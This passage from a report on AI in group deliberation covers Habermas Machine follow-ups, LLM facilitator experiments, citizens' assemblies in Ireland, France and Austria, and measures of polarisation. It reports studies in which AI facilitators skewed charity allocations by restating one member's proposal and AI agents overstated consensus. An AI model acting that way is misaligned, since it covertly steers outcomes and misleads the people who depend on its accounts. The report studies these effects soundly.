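None of the experiments, including the assembly, led to a decision. They show that people who disagree will often endorse the same wording and that some will change their minds. No participant was blocking a bill or had to defend the result to a party, a union or angry members.

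### Newer models and later tests

The models in these experiments are now very old. In 2024, the researchers tested whether a newer and far larger Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could replace part of the system. They gave it instructions, but no special training, to predict how participants would rank the statements. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model, which had learned from thousands of real rankings.

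This tested prediction, not writing, and Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times since. A current model could well write better statements than Chinchilla did. Its ability to predict people's rankings without training is less certain, because what was missing in 2024 was data about people's preferences, not general ability.

Some evidence suggests that the elaborate selection process may be unnecessary. Revel and Pénigaud describe a test of Generative Social Choice, a related method from 2023 that produces several statements to represent different parts of a group. Its developers also used a simple prompt to generate statements with a language model, and participants liked these about as much as those from the full method.

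*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used Gemma 2, a small downloadable model from Google, to compare the Habermas Machine's method with best-of-N, which generates several statements and keeps the one with the best score. Best-of-N did better at every number of candidates tested. On a scale where lower is better, the Habermas method scored 15.54 with one candidate statement, between 17 and 20 with intermediate numbers, and 15.55 with 50. There is no election with only one candidate, so by this measure the simulated election did not improve the statements.

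That contradicts the original finding that the election was the most valuable part of the system. The original finding deserves more weight because it relied on real participants' votes. In the 2025 test, language models scored each statement by calculating how surprising it was given the participants' opinions, but people won't necessarily sign a statement because it is unsurprising.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) also provides direct evidence against letting AI stand in for participants. Shao took records of 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule, and replayed each discussion with AI agents, giving each agent one person's initial answer.

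The human groups reached full consensus in 24% to 57% of cases, depending on how Shao counted people who stayed silent or never submitted a final answer. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always posted. In two further comparisons that reduced these differences, the AI groups agreed more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Agreement within an AI group also did not indicate whether its answer was right.

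These gaps may not carry over to political disputes, which usually have no correct solution as logic puzzles do. Still, real citizens may be more stubborn than the simulated ones with whom a mediator performs well. The same caution applies to the simulated preferences in Chooi and colleagues' work.

It matters even more for *Habermolt*, whose AI agents read, write and follow the discussion on users' behalf. If the agents agree more readily than the people they represent, the platform will report consensus that does not exist. Asking users to approve the final statement would be a sensible check.

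Governments have begun trying related systems. In July 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the MIT Governance Lab announced a collaboration with Washington Mayor Muriel Bowser's administration. Their platform, deliberation.io, has an AI that asks people about their views, a live display of preferences, and a tool that drafts policy summaries. Partners in Ghana have also used it. The platform works differently from the Habermas Machine, so its use in government is not a replication. Among these tests, only the virtual assembly repeated the original experiment with human participants, and DeepMind's own team ran it.

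### Merging small groups into large ones

DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine on groups of three to five people. A human mediator can handle a group that size but could not combine 1,000 opinions. A language model probably can, since the amount of text that the best models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. However, Tessler and colleagues worry in their follow-up that seeking endorsement from so many people would produce short, bland statements. The results would also be hard to check, because few people would read 1,000 opinions to find out whether the model had invented one.

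One proposal is to merge small groups in stages. A town could divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. Each of the 111 statements would be based on only ten inputs, so residents could check how their table's statement had fed into the next one.

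Nobody has shown that this works, and a minority could win, as in elections by district. Suppose six votes out of ten win at every stage, and each table or cluster counts as one vote in the next. A position could then win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Letting all 1,000 residents vote on the final statement would expose the problem but would not produce a better statement.

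Chooi and colleagues propose a different procedure. It generates many statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and removes the remaining statement that voter likes least, until one is left. The number of statements needed depends on how exact the guarantee must be, not on the size of the population.

For a tolerance of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula still requires about 10,800 statements, compared with 16 in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections. That is the worst case, and fewer will often be enough. But no one can pick their least favourite out of thousands of statements, so in practice a model would have to predict people's choices. The result would then depend on how accurately the model predicted each person's choices and on whether participants gave honest opinions.

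Breaking a deadlock may not require such large groups, because the parties who can block a bill are often few. The follow-up paper suggests, as a more speculative use, that an AI mediator could help rival parties or governments negotiate the text of a document. It could also be set to list what the parties agree on and what they still dispute, which would give negotiators an agenda. The negotiators would first have to agree to use it, and unlike the volunteers in the experiments, they would have good reasons to misstate what they could accept.

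## Language models as facilitators of live discussion

An AI facilitator is a language-model system that follows a live discussion and tries to improve it by summarising, drawing out quiet members, managing turns or suggesting better wording. In the Habermas Machine experiments, by contrast, participants never spoke to one another. Much of the appeal of AI facilitators is their low cost. Professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025).

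### When the software speaks and what it sees

A language model replies every time the software calls it, so designers need a rule for when to call it. The simplest rule is a timer. In an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators, and some participants complained that it disrupted the conversation or made them feel rushed.

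Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a more selective rule. Their software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, it asked GPT-5 to score three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment:

- a summary, which scored higher when people were discussing several things at once or asking what they had covered
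- a nudge, which scored higher when someone had said little or nothing
- a devil's advocate message, which scored higher when everyone agreed quickly without considering alternatives

If the best score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If anyone posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again.

Both teams gave the model the running transcript but withheld the facts on which the decision depended, so it could not just give the answer. However, Córdova and colleagues told the facilitator that addressed the whole group which member held which kind of information, for example that one had the ratings for teaching and mentorship. This gave it a good basis for choosing whom to ask about what, an advantage that a mediator in a real dispute rarely has.

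These facilitators worked on the process and were not supposed to contribute opinions. ArgumentBot, the subject of *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), instead looks for an argument that nobody has raised and posts it with the words "Have you considered". In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, it widened the range of arguments in ten-minute group discussions, even when participants knew it was an AI. Two of the researchers had prepared the explanations that went with the arguments. Whoever compiles the arguments for such a bot helps to decide what people talk about.

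### Rewording messages between opponents

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran an early experiment with live political conversation. They recruited 1,574 people to discuss American gun laws in pairs, with one partner who wanted stricter laws and one who thought the laws were about right or too strict (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023).

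In randomly selected pairs, one partner had help from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. On every other turn, the software held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the other side's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

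The people who received the reworded messages benefited most. They rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats, and scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' views. The gain in respect reached about 6 points in chats that ran to full length, but only 44% of participants had a full-length chat. The writers who used the software did not rate their conversations higher, although their respect for opponents rose by nearly as much as their partners'.

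Participants' views on gun laws changed no more in the assisted chats than in the unassisted ones. This was what Argyle and colleagues had hoped for, since they wanted to improve conversations without persuading anyone. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect on either measure.

A tool like this could help negotiators keep talking, especially as the benefits seemed largest in pairs that disagreed most at the start. But negotiations can last much longer than one chat, so the parties would probably have to keep using the tool. They would also need another way to find acceptable terms, since the software only changed how people expressed their positions.

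### Dividing money among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an LLM facilitator could help groups agree on how to spend money. The researchers had $7,200 to give to nine charities. Participants met in groups of three for three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, they privately divided a budget among the charities, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then divided it again. The researchers gave more weight in the final payout to groups whose members agreed more closely.

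The larger of two studies had 675 participants in 225 groups. Each group had one round of discussion without a facilitator and two facilitated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed different instructions in each. In one, the model mainly summarised. In the other, which the researchers call principles-based, it checked for six common failures, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and intervened when it detected one.

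| Average result | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
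| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither kind of facilitation produced a statistically significant gain in agreement over no facilitation, or made participation more equal. Yet when participants compared the rounds afterwards, they preferred having a facilitator, and many said it had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". It seems to have arisen in hindsight, because when participants rated the round without a facilitator at the time, they felt just as well heard.

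The task may partly explain why agreement did not improve. The median group reached a score of 100 after discussion without any help, which left little for a facilitator to improve. Participants who cared more about the outcome were keener to have a facilitator, so facilitation may be more welcome in disputes with higher stakes.

A smaller study, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared three small, fast models from 2025 under the same short instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people in the group wrote about 116 between them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, and the people wrote about 100. Participants still preferred these two models to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote 226 words. A stronger model might be more concise, but it could not raise agreement that was already at the top of the scale.

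Facilitation did affect where the money went. In the larger study, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in principles-based rounds than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less in summarising rounds. The larger drop is about a sixth of what a charity would receive in an equal three-way split. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two kinds of facilitation, some shifts would appear by chance. However, they calculated that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce shifts as large as these two (p < 0.001).

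The researchers suggest from the transcripts that the facilitator often restated one person's unusual proposal, which gave it more authority and made it a starting point for the others. An organiser who looked only at agreement scores would not notice this. A neutral-sounding summary in a budget negotiation could similarly favour one party just by repeating its opening figure.

### Information split among members

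In a second type of experiment, called a hidden-profile task, each member of a group gets only part of the information needed for a decision. Groups usually do badly because they spend too long discussing what everyone already knows.

Córdova and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The group held ten ratings for each candidate. Everyone saw four of them, and each member saw two more that nobody else could see. Candidate A had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each. But each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so members had to combine what they knew.

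The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions. Groups had no facilitator, one facilitator that wrote to everyone, or a separate facilitator for each member, whose messages only that member saw.

| Result | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups unanimous for the right candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
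| Private ratings shared about that candidate (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

With either kind of facilitator, the odds of success were about 2.7 times as high as without one, though this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). Members shared significantly more private information about the right candidate only when the facilitator wrote to everybody. Groups whose facilitator wrote privately instead repeated shared information about half as often, after the researchers adjusted for how much each group talked and how many ratings it covered.

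A group succeeded only if all three members voted for candidate A. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, so part of the improvement may reflect greater agreement rather than better judgement. The researchers excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote, which could bias the comparison if facilitation affected who dropped out.

Participants did not seem to notice that facilitation had helped. Facilitated groups made many more correct decisions, but they rated their discussions, including how well they had pooled information, about the same as other groups did. They also reported the same workload, sent a similar number of messages and shared the talking no more equally. In the charity study, people preferred facilitation that had not increased agreement. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor measure of whether a facilitator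 works.

Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, even though both led to the same number of correct decisions. Some disliked that the private facilitators sent each member different messages. Rival parties would probably object more strongly, since neither could check what the software was sending the other.

The earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues is a reason for caution. It asked 1,475 people in 281 five-member groups to choose a host city for a sporting event. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and the share of groups in which every member contributed something new rose from 39% to 61%. Yet 23% of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of those with a human one. These differences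 were small enough to be due to chance. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show how the software compares with professionals.

It is hard to tell why one facilitator improved decisions and the other did not. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, timed its messages more carefully and had it challenge early agreement. Their task was also easier in one important respect, because one member of each group favoured the right candidate from the start. In the city task, all five members had information that pointed to the same wrong choice, and groups gave too much weight to facts about that city even after hearing other facts. People in political arguments can probably also hear new information without changing their minds.

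### Stanford's automated moderator

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform has a longer record in actual public deliberation. Its developers built it for Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, which normally need a trained moderator in every small group. In an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Alice Siu of the polling team says the ambition is "hundreds of thousands of groups all deliberating at the same time".

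*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the software runs a discussion. Groups of 8 to 15 people meet by video and speak one at a time. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue visible to everyone, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group. It also prompts anyone silent for a set period, typically three minutes, and sometimes suggests the argument on the agenda that the group has discussed least. Participants can vote to move to the next topic. If they don't, the software usually moves them on when they have used 120% of the time allowed.

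The platform manages discussion mostly through timers, queues and votes. AI transcribes the speech, tracks which arguments people have covered and flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide whether to step in. The developers deliberately kept the AI's role small, and the platform does not summarise the discussion, correct false statements or push people towards agreement.

More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The largest deliberation, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries.

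The best comparison with human moderators comes from a 2023 experiment in Finland, where researchers randomly assigned people to a face-to-face discussion with a human moderator, a video call with a human moderator, or Stanford's platform without one. The topics included drug policy and fuel taxes. According to Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. Results were similar in a later audio-only trial in Nepal that compared the platform with face-to-face discussion.

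This is good evidence that an ordinary policy discussion can work without a human moderator in every room. It is weaker evidence about language models that summarise or challenge a group, because the platform avoids both. Deliberative Polls also don't ask participants to reach agreement, so even with a perfect automated moderator, the parties to a deadlock would still have to work out the terms of any deal.

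### How far these tasks resemble a political dispute

In the hiring task, each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose the right candidate, so nobody gained by withholding information. The closest political equivalent is a deadlock in which both sides could benefit from a deal but don't know enough about each other to see it. vTaiwan's Uber meeting partly fit this description, since it took a direct question to reveal that Uber's representatives could not name the company's insurer. A facilitator that tracks what nobody has mentioned might prompt such questions. But prompting would not remove negotiators' reasons for hiding how much they would concede. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer.

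The charity task was closer to politics because it had no correct answer and involved real money. However, the $7,200 came to only about $25 per group, and none of it went to the participants. The rules also rewarded agreement, whereas a political party may gain more by refusing to agree. Money is also easy to divide, so two people who want to give a charity 20% and 40% can settle on 30%. Supporters and opponents of caning in Taiwan had no such midpoint.

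Participants in Argyle and colleagues' experiment discussed a real political conflict but had nothing to decide. Nobody in the three chat experiments, on hiring, charities and guns, had to defend a compromise to an organisation's members or had the power to veto a law. A better test would put an AI facilitator in some meetings, but not others, of working groups where officials and affected businesses already negotiate. Researchers could record each party's proposals before the discussion, then check whether the facilitator's summaries gave any party's proposals more weight than the group did.

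## Citizens' assemblies and what AI has added to them

A citizens' assembly gives people several weekends to talk, whereas the experiments with AI facilitators mostly gave them a few minutes, and an official body has usually agreed to receive the assembly's recommendations. *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'* (Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 105 assemblies in Europe between 2000 and 2020. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* puts the worldwide total at over 1,000 if citizens' juries and similar forums are included. Nearly all of them predate the current language models, so the short record of assemblies with AI can be compared with a long record without it.

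### How Snohomish County ran one

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on how its government should use AI. It followed the usual steps of a lottery, evidence, small-group discussion, drafting, a vote and an official response.

Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters. Its director told the public-management writers Barrett and Greene that it also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then chose 40 people who reflected the county's population. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents deliberated. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a local radio reporter who attended, reports 29. The counts probably differ because only "the majority" of those selected took part, as Barrett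 and Greene put it.

Members met for three weekends and received $500 each. They questioned academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. Then they wrote proposals and posted them on the classroom walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, but some members preferred a limit of 5%.

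On the last day the members voted anonymously by phone, and 35 recommendations reached the required 80%. These included having a human make every final decision and telling residents when AI had helped to answer their emails. A proposal to use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments fell short with 79%. If all 29 voted, one more vote would have passed it.

Members were due to present their report to the county council on 8 July. Councillors said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but had not promised to adopt any. The county executive had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for employees they had never heard from. Nate Nehring, a councillor who sponsored the assembly, had wanted the county's IT staff to attend.

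Snohomish County held an assembly about AI, but nothing in KNKX's detailed account suggests that AI helped to run it. People led the discussions, mainly using sticky notes and role play. The assembly also did not start from a deadlock. The county was already using AI, and its councillors wanted to know what residents expected of it.

### Ireland's abortion referendum and France's climate convention

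Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known example of a citizens' assembly that helped to end a deadlock. Since 1983, the constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and only a referendum could change that. The main parties were divided internally, and successive governments had avoided the question. In 2016, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to match the population, with a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on abortion, heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and voted by secret ballot in April 2017. Of those voting, 87% voted against keeping the provision in full, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful for any reason, though they disagreed about how late in pregnancy it should be allowed.

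A committee of both houses of parliament then spent three months on the assembly's report. In December 2017 it proposed repealing the provision and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks, which gave ministers terms they could turn into a bill. Micheál Martin, who led the largest opposition party, announced his support the following month, although many of his legislators disagreed. The government published the outline of a bill before the referendum, so voters knew what law it planned to introduce. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted for the change, and parliament passed the new law that December.

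Opponents of abortion never accepted these terms, and the assembly did not reconcile the two sides. It probably didn't create the majority either, since polls had already shown support for some change. It seems to have mattered most to hesitant politicians, who learned that ordinary citizens would go further than expected after hearing the evidence. The referendum then let the public outvote those who still objected.

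France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had a much broader task. After the yellow-vest protests, which began over fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 residents chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they wrote 149 proposals. Macron had promised to submit their proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation.

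President Emmanuel Macron immediately rejected three proposals from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, including a lower motorway speed limit and a levy on dividends. Ministries and parliament then weakened many of the others. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. A plan to put climate protection in the constitution failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the promised referendum never took place. When members met in February 2021 to assess the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

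Both assemblies had a lottery, expert evidence and months of work, so these features can't explain the difference. Ireland's assembly treated abortion as a single question that parliament couldn't settle alone. Its recommendations went to a cross-party committee, whose members then had a stake in them, and finally to voters. France's convention produced a long list of measures, many with their own organised opponents, and relied on one politician's promise. *Citizen participation in climate politics* (Griessler, Alonso Raposo and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies political backing as important to European climate assemblies and unequal political power as a barrier.

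Even in Ireland, success depended on the subject. The same assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments, which Ireland still does not have.

### Austria's Klimarat and its Polis vote

The Irish example helped inspire Austria's climate assembly, the Klimarat. Michael Bernhard, a member of parliament for the liberal NEOS party, proposed one after seeing what had happened in Ireland, according to Paice and Rausch in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. Parliament adjourned his motion. Then 380,590 people, about 6% of Austrian voters, signed a petition that included the same demand. In March 2021 the two governing parties and NEOS passed a resolution in favour, without the support of the Social Democrats or the far-right Freedom Party.

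Organisers selected 100 people by lot, of whom 84 committed to serve, according to the Computational Democracy Project. They met for six weekends between January and June 2022, and 15 scientists advised them. Ten working groups covered energy, housing, mobility, food and land use, and production and consumption.

Paice and Rausch, who ran the Polis stage, wanted the assembly to hear from the wider public before it settled its recommendations. After the fourth weekend, the working groups put about 100 draft ideas on Polis in five conversations. Austria's largest tabloid reported the launch on its front page. Over 12 days, 5,000 to 6,000 people cast about 833,000 votes and submitted 5,761 statements.

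The number of statements became a problem. On mobility, people submitted more than 2,100, and the average voter voted on 95. Assembly members who had asked friends for their views learned that the friends had to vote on hundreds of other statements before they reached the assembly's own. The organisers labelled the assembly's statements "Climate Council" and, for a time, used a function meant for demographic questions to show them first. Paice and Rausch acknowledge that the label may have influenced votes and that using the function this way would have slightly distorted the opinion groups.

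In all five conversations, Polis found a larger group that favoured strong climate measures and a smaller, more sceptical one. On housing, 64% of the larger group wanted to make owners replace old heating systems, while 72% of the smaller group disagreed. But the two groups agreed on many other measures, such as reducing food waste, making products repairable and improving international rail.

### What the assembly did with the online votes

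The working groups received the Polis results on their fifth weekend, in a session of just under four hours that also had to cover the scientists' comments on their drafts. Many groups gave priority to the scientists' comments and barely consulted Polis. Some members doubted the results because nobody knew how well the voters represented Austria, and the organisers had not collected demographic data. According to the facilitators, the votes reassured some groups that the public would accept their ideas, and one group turned a cluster of public suggestions into a recommendation.

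Praprotnik and colleagues conducted the academic evaluation of the Klimarat's effect on its members and the public. They interviewed eight members, who liked the idea of involving the public but judged the online campaign "exclusively critically", saying that taking part, or even reading the contributions, took far too long. Eight people are only a tenth of the assembly, but Paice and Rausch, who had good reason to present the exercise favourably, agree that it fell short.

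Members were much happier with the assembly itself. By the last weekend they gave it an average mark of 1.4 on the Austrian school scale, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Nearly half would have liked it to last longer. The European Society for Ecological Economics' *Climate assemblies* reports that the wider evaluation also found the process had informed members and supported strong recommendations, as its organisers had hoped. The evaluation's sponsors, the climate ministry and the European Climate Foundation, were not neutral about climate policy, but this doesn't explain why members rated the meetings highly and the online vote poorly.

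The final list of 93 recommendations also suggests that Polis had little influence. It includes repairable products and better international rail, which both opinion groups supported, but members might well have proposed these anyway. It also includes lower speed limits, severe restrictions on advertising for climate-damaging products and a climate commission, all of which had divided Polis voters. After five weekends of evidence, members may have had good reasons to go further than those voters. But Paice and Rausch regret that the report did not show how it had addressed the sceptical groups' concerns.

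The assembly's decision rule also made internal opposition hard to see. A recommendation passed unless ten or more members raised a "serious objection", which meant arguing that it conflicted with climate neutrality by 2040 or with the goals the assembly had adopted on its first weekend. Those goals included social justice, but a member who simply disliked a measure had no clear ground for objecting. No recommendation drew more than nine objections, so all 93 passed.

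### The Austrian government's response

Members presented their report to two ministers on 4 July 2022, and the climate ministry published a written response that November. In 2023 Bernhard and other members of parliament asked what had happened to each recommendation. The reply by Gewessler (2023), the Green climate minister, is 65 pages long, far more than most consultations get. But on several of the most important recommendations, it describes either a lack of agreement or policies already under way.

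| Subject | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| A constitutional right to climate protection | Legally possible, according to an opinion from 2021, but without a political majority |
| A new climate protection law | Still a draft under discussion within the government |
| An independent climate commission | A scientific advisory board formed part of the same draft |
| Effective carbon pricing | In force since October 2022, in line with the government's existing programme |
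| Electricity from renewable sources | A law in force since July 2021, before the assembly met |

The members of parliament asked whether the government planned a carbon price of €120 a tonne by 2025 and €240 by 2030. Gewessler replied that the price would rise from €30 to €55 by 2025, that the market would set it from 2027, and that the government had to consider the effect on households.

The climate protection law had clearly stalled. Austria's existing law set emission limits only up to 2020, and parliament had already called for a new one in a March 2021 resolution. The assembly then recommended passing one immediately. Fifteen months after the assembly reported, the coalition parties were still discussing the draft because they couldn't agree on it. The constitutional right needed a two-thirds majority, which the governing parties didn't have on their own.

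On the assembly's last weekend, 54% of members thought politicians would try to implement its proposals and 41% did not. In interviews, members described most of the politicians who had come to speak to them as uninterested or arrogant.

### AI tools inside assemblies since 2024

Polis produced more text than the Klimarat's members could read. Language models could have helped, but they were not yet widely available. Praprotnik and colleagues recommended that someone group the public's ideas and present them more clearly. Sensemaker did roughly this in Bowling Green three years later.

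More recent assemblies have used AI mainly to record and study what members say. At the 2024 Deschutes assembly on youth homelessness, researchers recorded every session, including the small groups. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the funders, says they used an AI-enhanced platform from the nonprofit Cortico to synthesise the discussions and make the process more transparent. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step towards developing a more transparent, inclusive democratic process* (2024) describes the purpose as learning what makes deliberation effective. The recommendations appear in the members' own words, not the AI's, and staff added and edited nothing.

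Before the assembly met, the local authorities in Deschutes had promised a public response. DemocracyNext's *A year of action in Deschutes County* reports that local leaders have since been working to put the 23 proposals into practice. The report is not independent, because DemocracyNext helped to organise the assembly. It says the proposals themselves shaped the local response, and there is no sign that the recordings changed what officials did.

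Recordings may be more valuable as evidence. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) uses AI to trace how ideas develop into recommendations or disappear. With such a record of the Klimarat, evaluators could have checked whether each recommendation began with the public, the scientists or the members. They would still have needed government documents to find out whether a recommendation changed a law.

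MIT's researchers have also had students test prototypes. The Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC hosts its second Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly* (2025) describes 19 undergraduates who met over three days to propose ways to make the campus more sustainable. The students asked why the researchers wanted the audio recordings. Trials like this are a good way to find faults in software before a real assembly depends on it, but the students were not trying to resolve a political dispute.

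A Finnish assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025 gave AI a larger role. Its organisers tested language models for drafting questions to experts and for summarising, ranking and editing the arguments in members' written statement. They evaluated the tools through observation and surveys of participants and facilitators. These methods can show whether people found the help useful, but not whether the finished statement had more influence on a government.

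In France, developers have used AI to let anyone ask questions about a citizens' convention. The software searches the recorded debates and summarises what it finds. One of the developers told Democracy Technologies that hardly anyone watches a three-hour video of a plenary session. He also argued that searching the debates first reduces the risk of invented answers. The design is sensible, but a measured error rate would be better evidence of the tool's accuracy. A tool like this might matter most before a referendum like Ireland's, when voters have to judge the recommendations of an assembly they didn't attend.

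Other proposals remain largely untested. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* lists 11 possible uses across the stages of an assembly and assesses them using existing research, four interviews and one case study. The best-documented practical gain is still the time that facilitators of the Belgian panel saved on notes in 2023. DeepMind's virtual assembly with the Habermas Machine measured changes in opinion, but no government was expecting its conclusions.

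Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), writing for DemocracyNext, argue that people learn to deliberate by practising, and that technological shortcuts could weaken this skill. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but the Klimarat offers some support for it. Its members founded an association to promote their recommendations, and six of the eight interviewees immediately agreed to join. People who had only approved a machine's draft might have been less willing to spend their free time defending it.

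### Whether AI moved a stalled decision

None of these cases shows AI moving a stalled decision. Ireland changed its constitution after an assembly that did not depend on AI, and whose recommendations went through a parliamentary committee and a binding referendum. Austria's assembly had Polis, thousands of online participants and a detailed reply from the minister, but the climate law remained stalled. In Deschutes, AI was used mainly to document the assembly's work, and the recipients of its recommendations had already agreed to respond.

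Too few assemblies have combined AI with a real deadlock to rule out a useful effect. A current language model could probably have reduced the Klimarat's 5,761 public statements to a few pages for each working group and set out the sceptics' objections clearly. Members might then have written terms that more Austrians would accept. But the coalition would still have had to agree on a climate law, and supporters of the constitutional right would still have needed opposition votes.

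## Whether these processes reduce polarisation

A process may reduce polarisation even if it does not change the law, and organisers often count this as a success. Reduced polarisation can mean any of four outcomes, which researchers measure in different ways.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Finding agreement that already existed | Votes on statements, counted once within each opposing group |
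| Moving closer on policy | The distance between the two sides' average positions, before and after |
| Disliking opponents less | Ratings of each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), before and after |
| Effects that last or spread | The same questions weeks or months later, or put to people who did not take part |

Issue polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. A common measure of it subtracts a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, so someone who rates their own party 70 and the other 20 scores 50. The score falls if they come to like the other party more, but also if they come to like their own less.

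Before-and-after measurements need a control group, whose members answer the same questions at the same times without taking part. Otherwise researchers can't tell the effect of a discussion from the effect of that month's news.

### Twenty points of unity

The way software ranks statements can make a divided public look united. Suppose a town is split evenly over building houses on a park. Residents submit 1,000 statements. Twenty are uncontroversial, such as "new homes should have working drains", and 90% of each camp agrees with each one. The other 980 concern the dispute, and 80% of one camp and 20% of the other agree with each one.

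Multiplying the two percentages, as Polis roughly does, gives each uncontroversial statement a score of 0.81 and each disputed one 0.16. The 20 uncontroversial statements rank highest, so the organisers can announce 20 points of unity even though nobody has changed their mind and the town is as divided over the park as before.

The number of points of unity is a poor measure of how united the town is, because it rises with the number of statements. With 2,000 statements in the same proportions, there would be 40. Chance can add more when few people vote on each statement. If each camp were evenly split on the 980 disputed statements, and only ten people from each camp voted on each one, about three would still win at least 80% support in both camps by chance.

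Software built to find agreement should rank the statements with the most agreement first, but organisers should not publish only the top of the list. Readers also need to know how many statements there were and how people voted on the question that caused the dispute. In Taiwan's caning debate, for example, agreement on preventing drunk driving did not resolve the argument over caning.

### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

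Defenders of opinion mapping can reply that people may not know they already agree. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* reports that Democrats and Republicans underestimate each other's support for democratic principles. One possible reason is that people judge ordinary voters by the behaviour of politicians and a few highly visible partisans, such as the Republicans who stormed the Capitol after the 2020 election.

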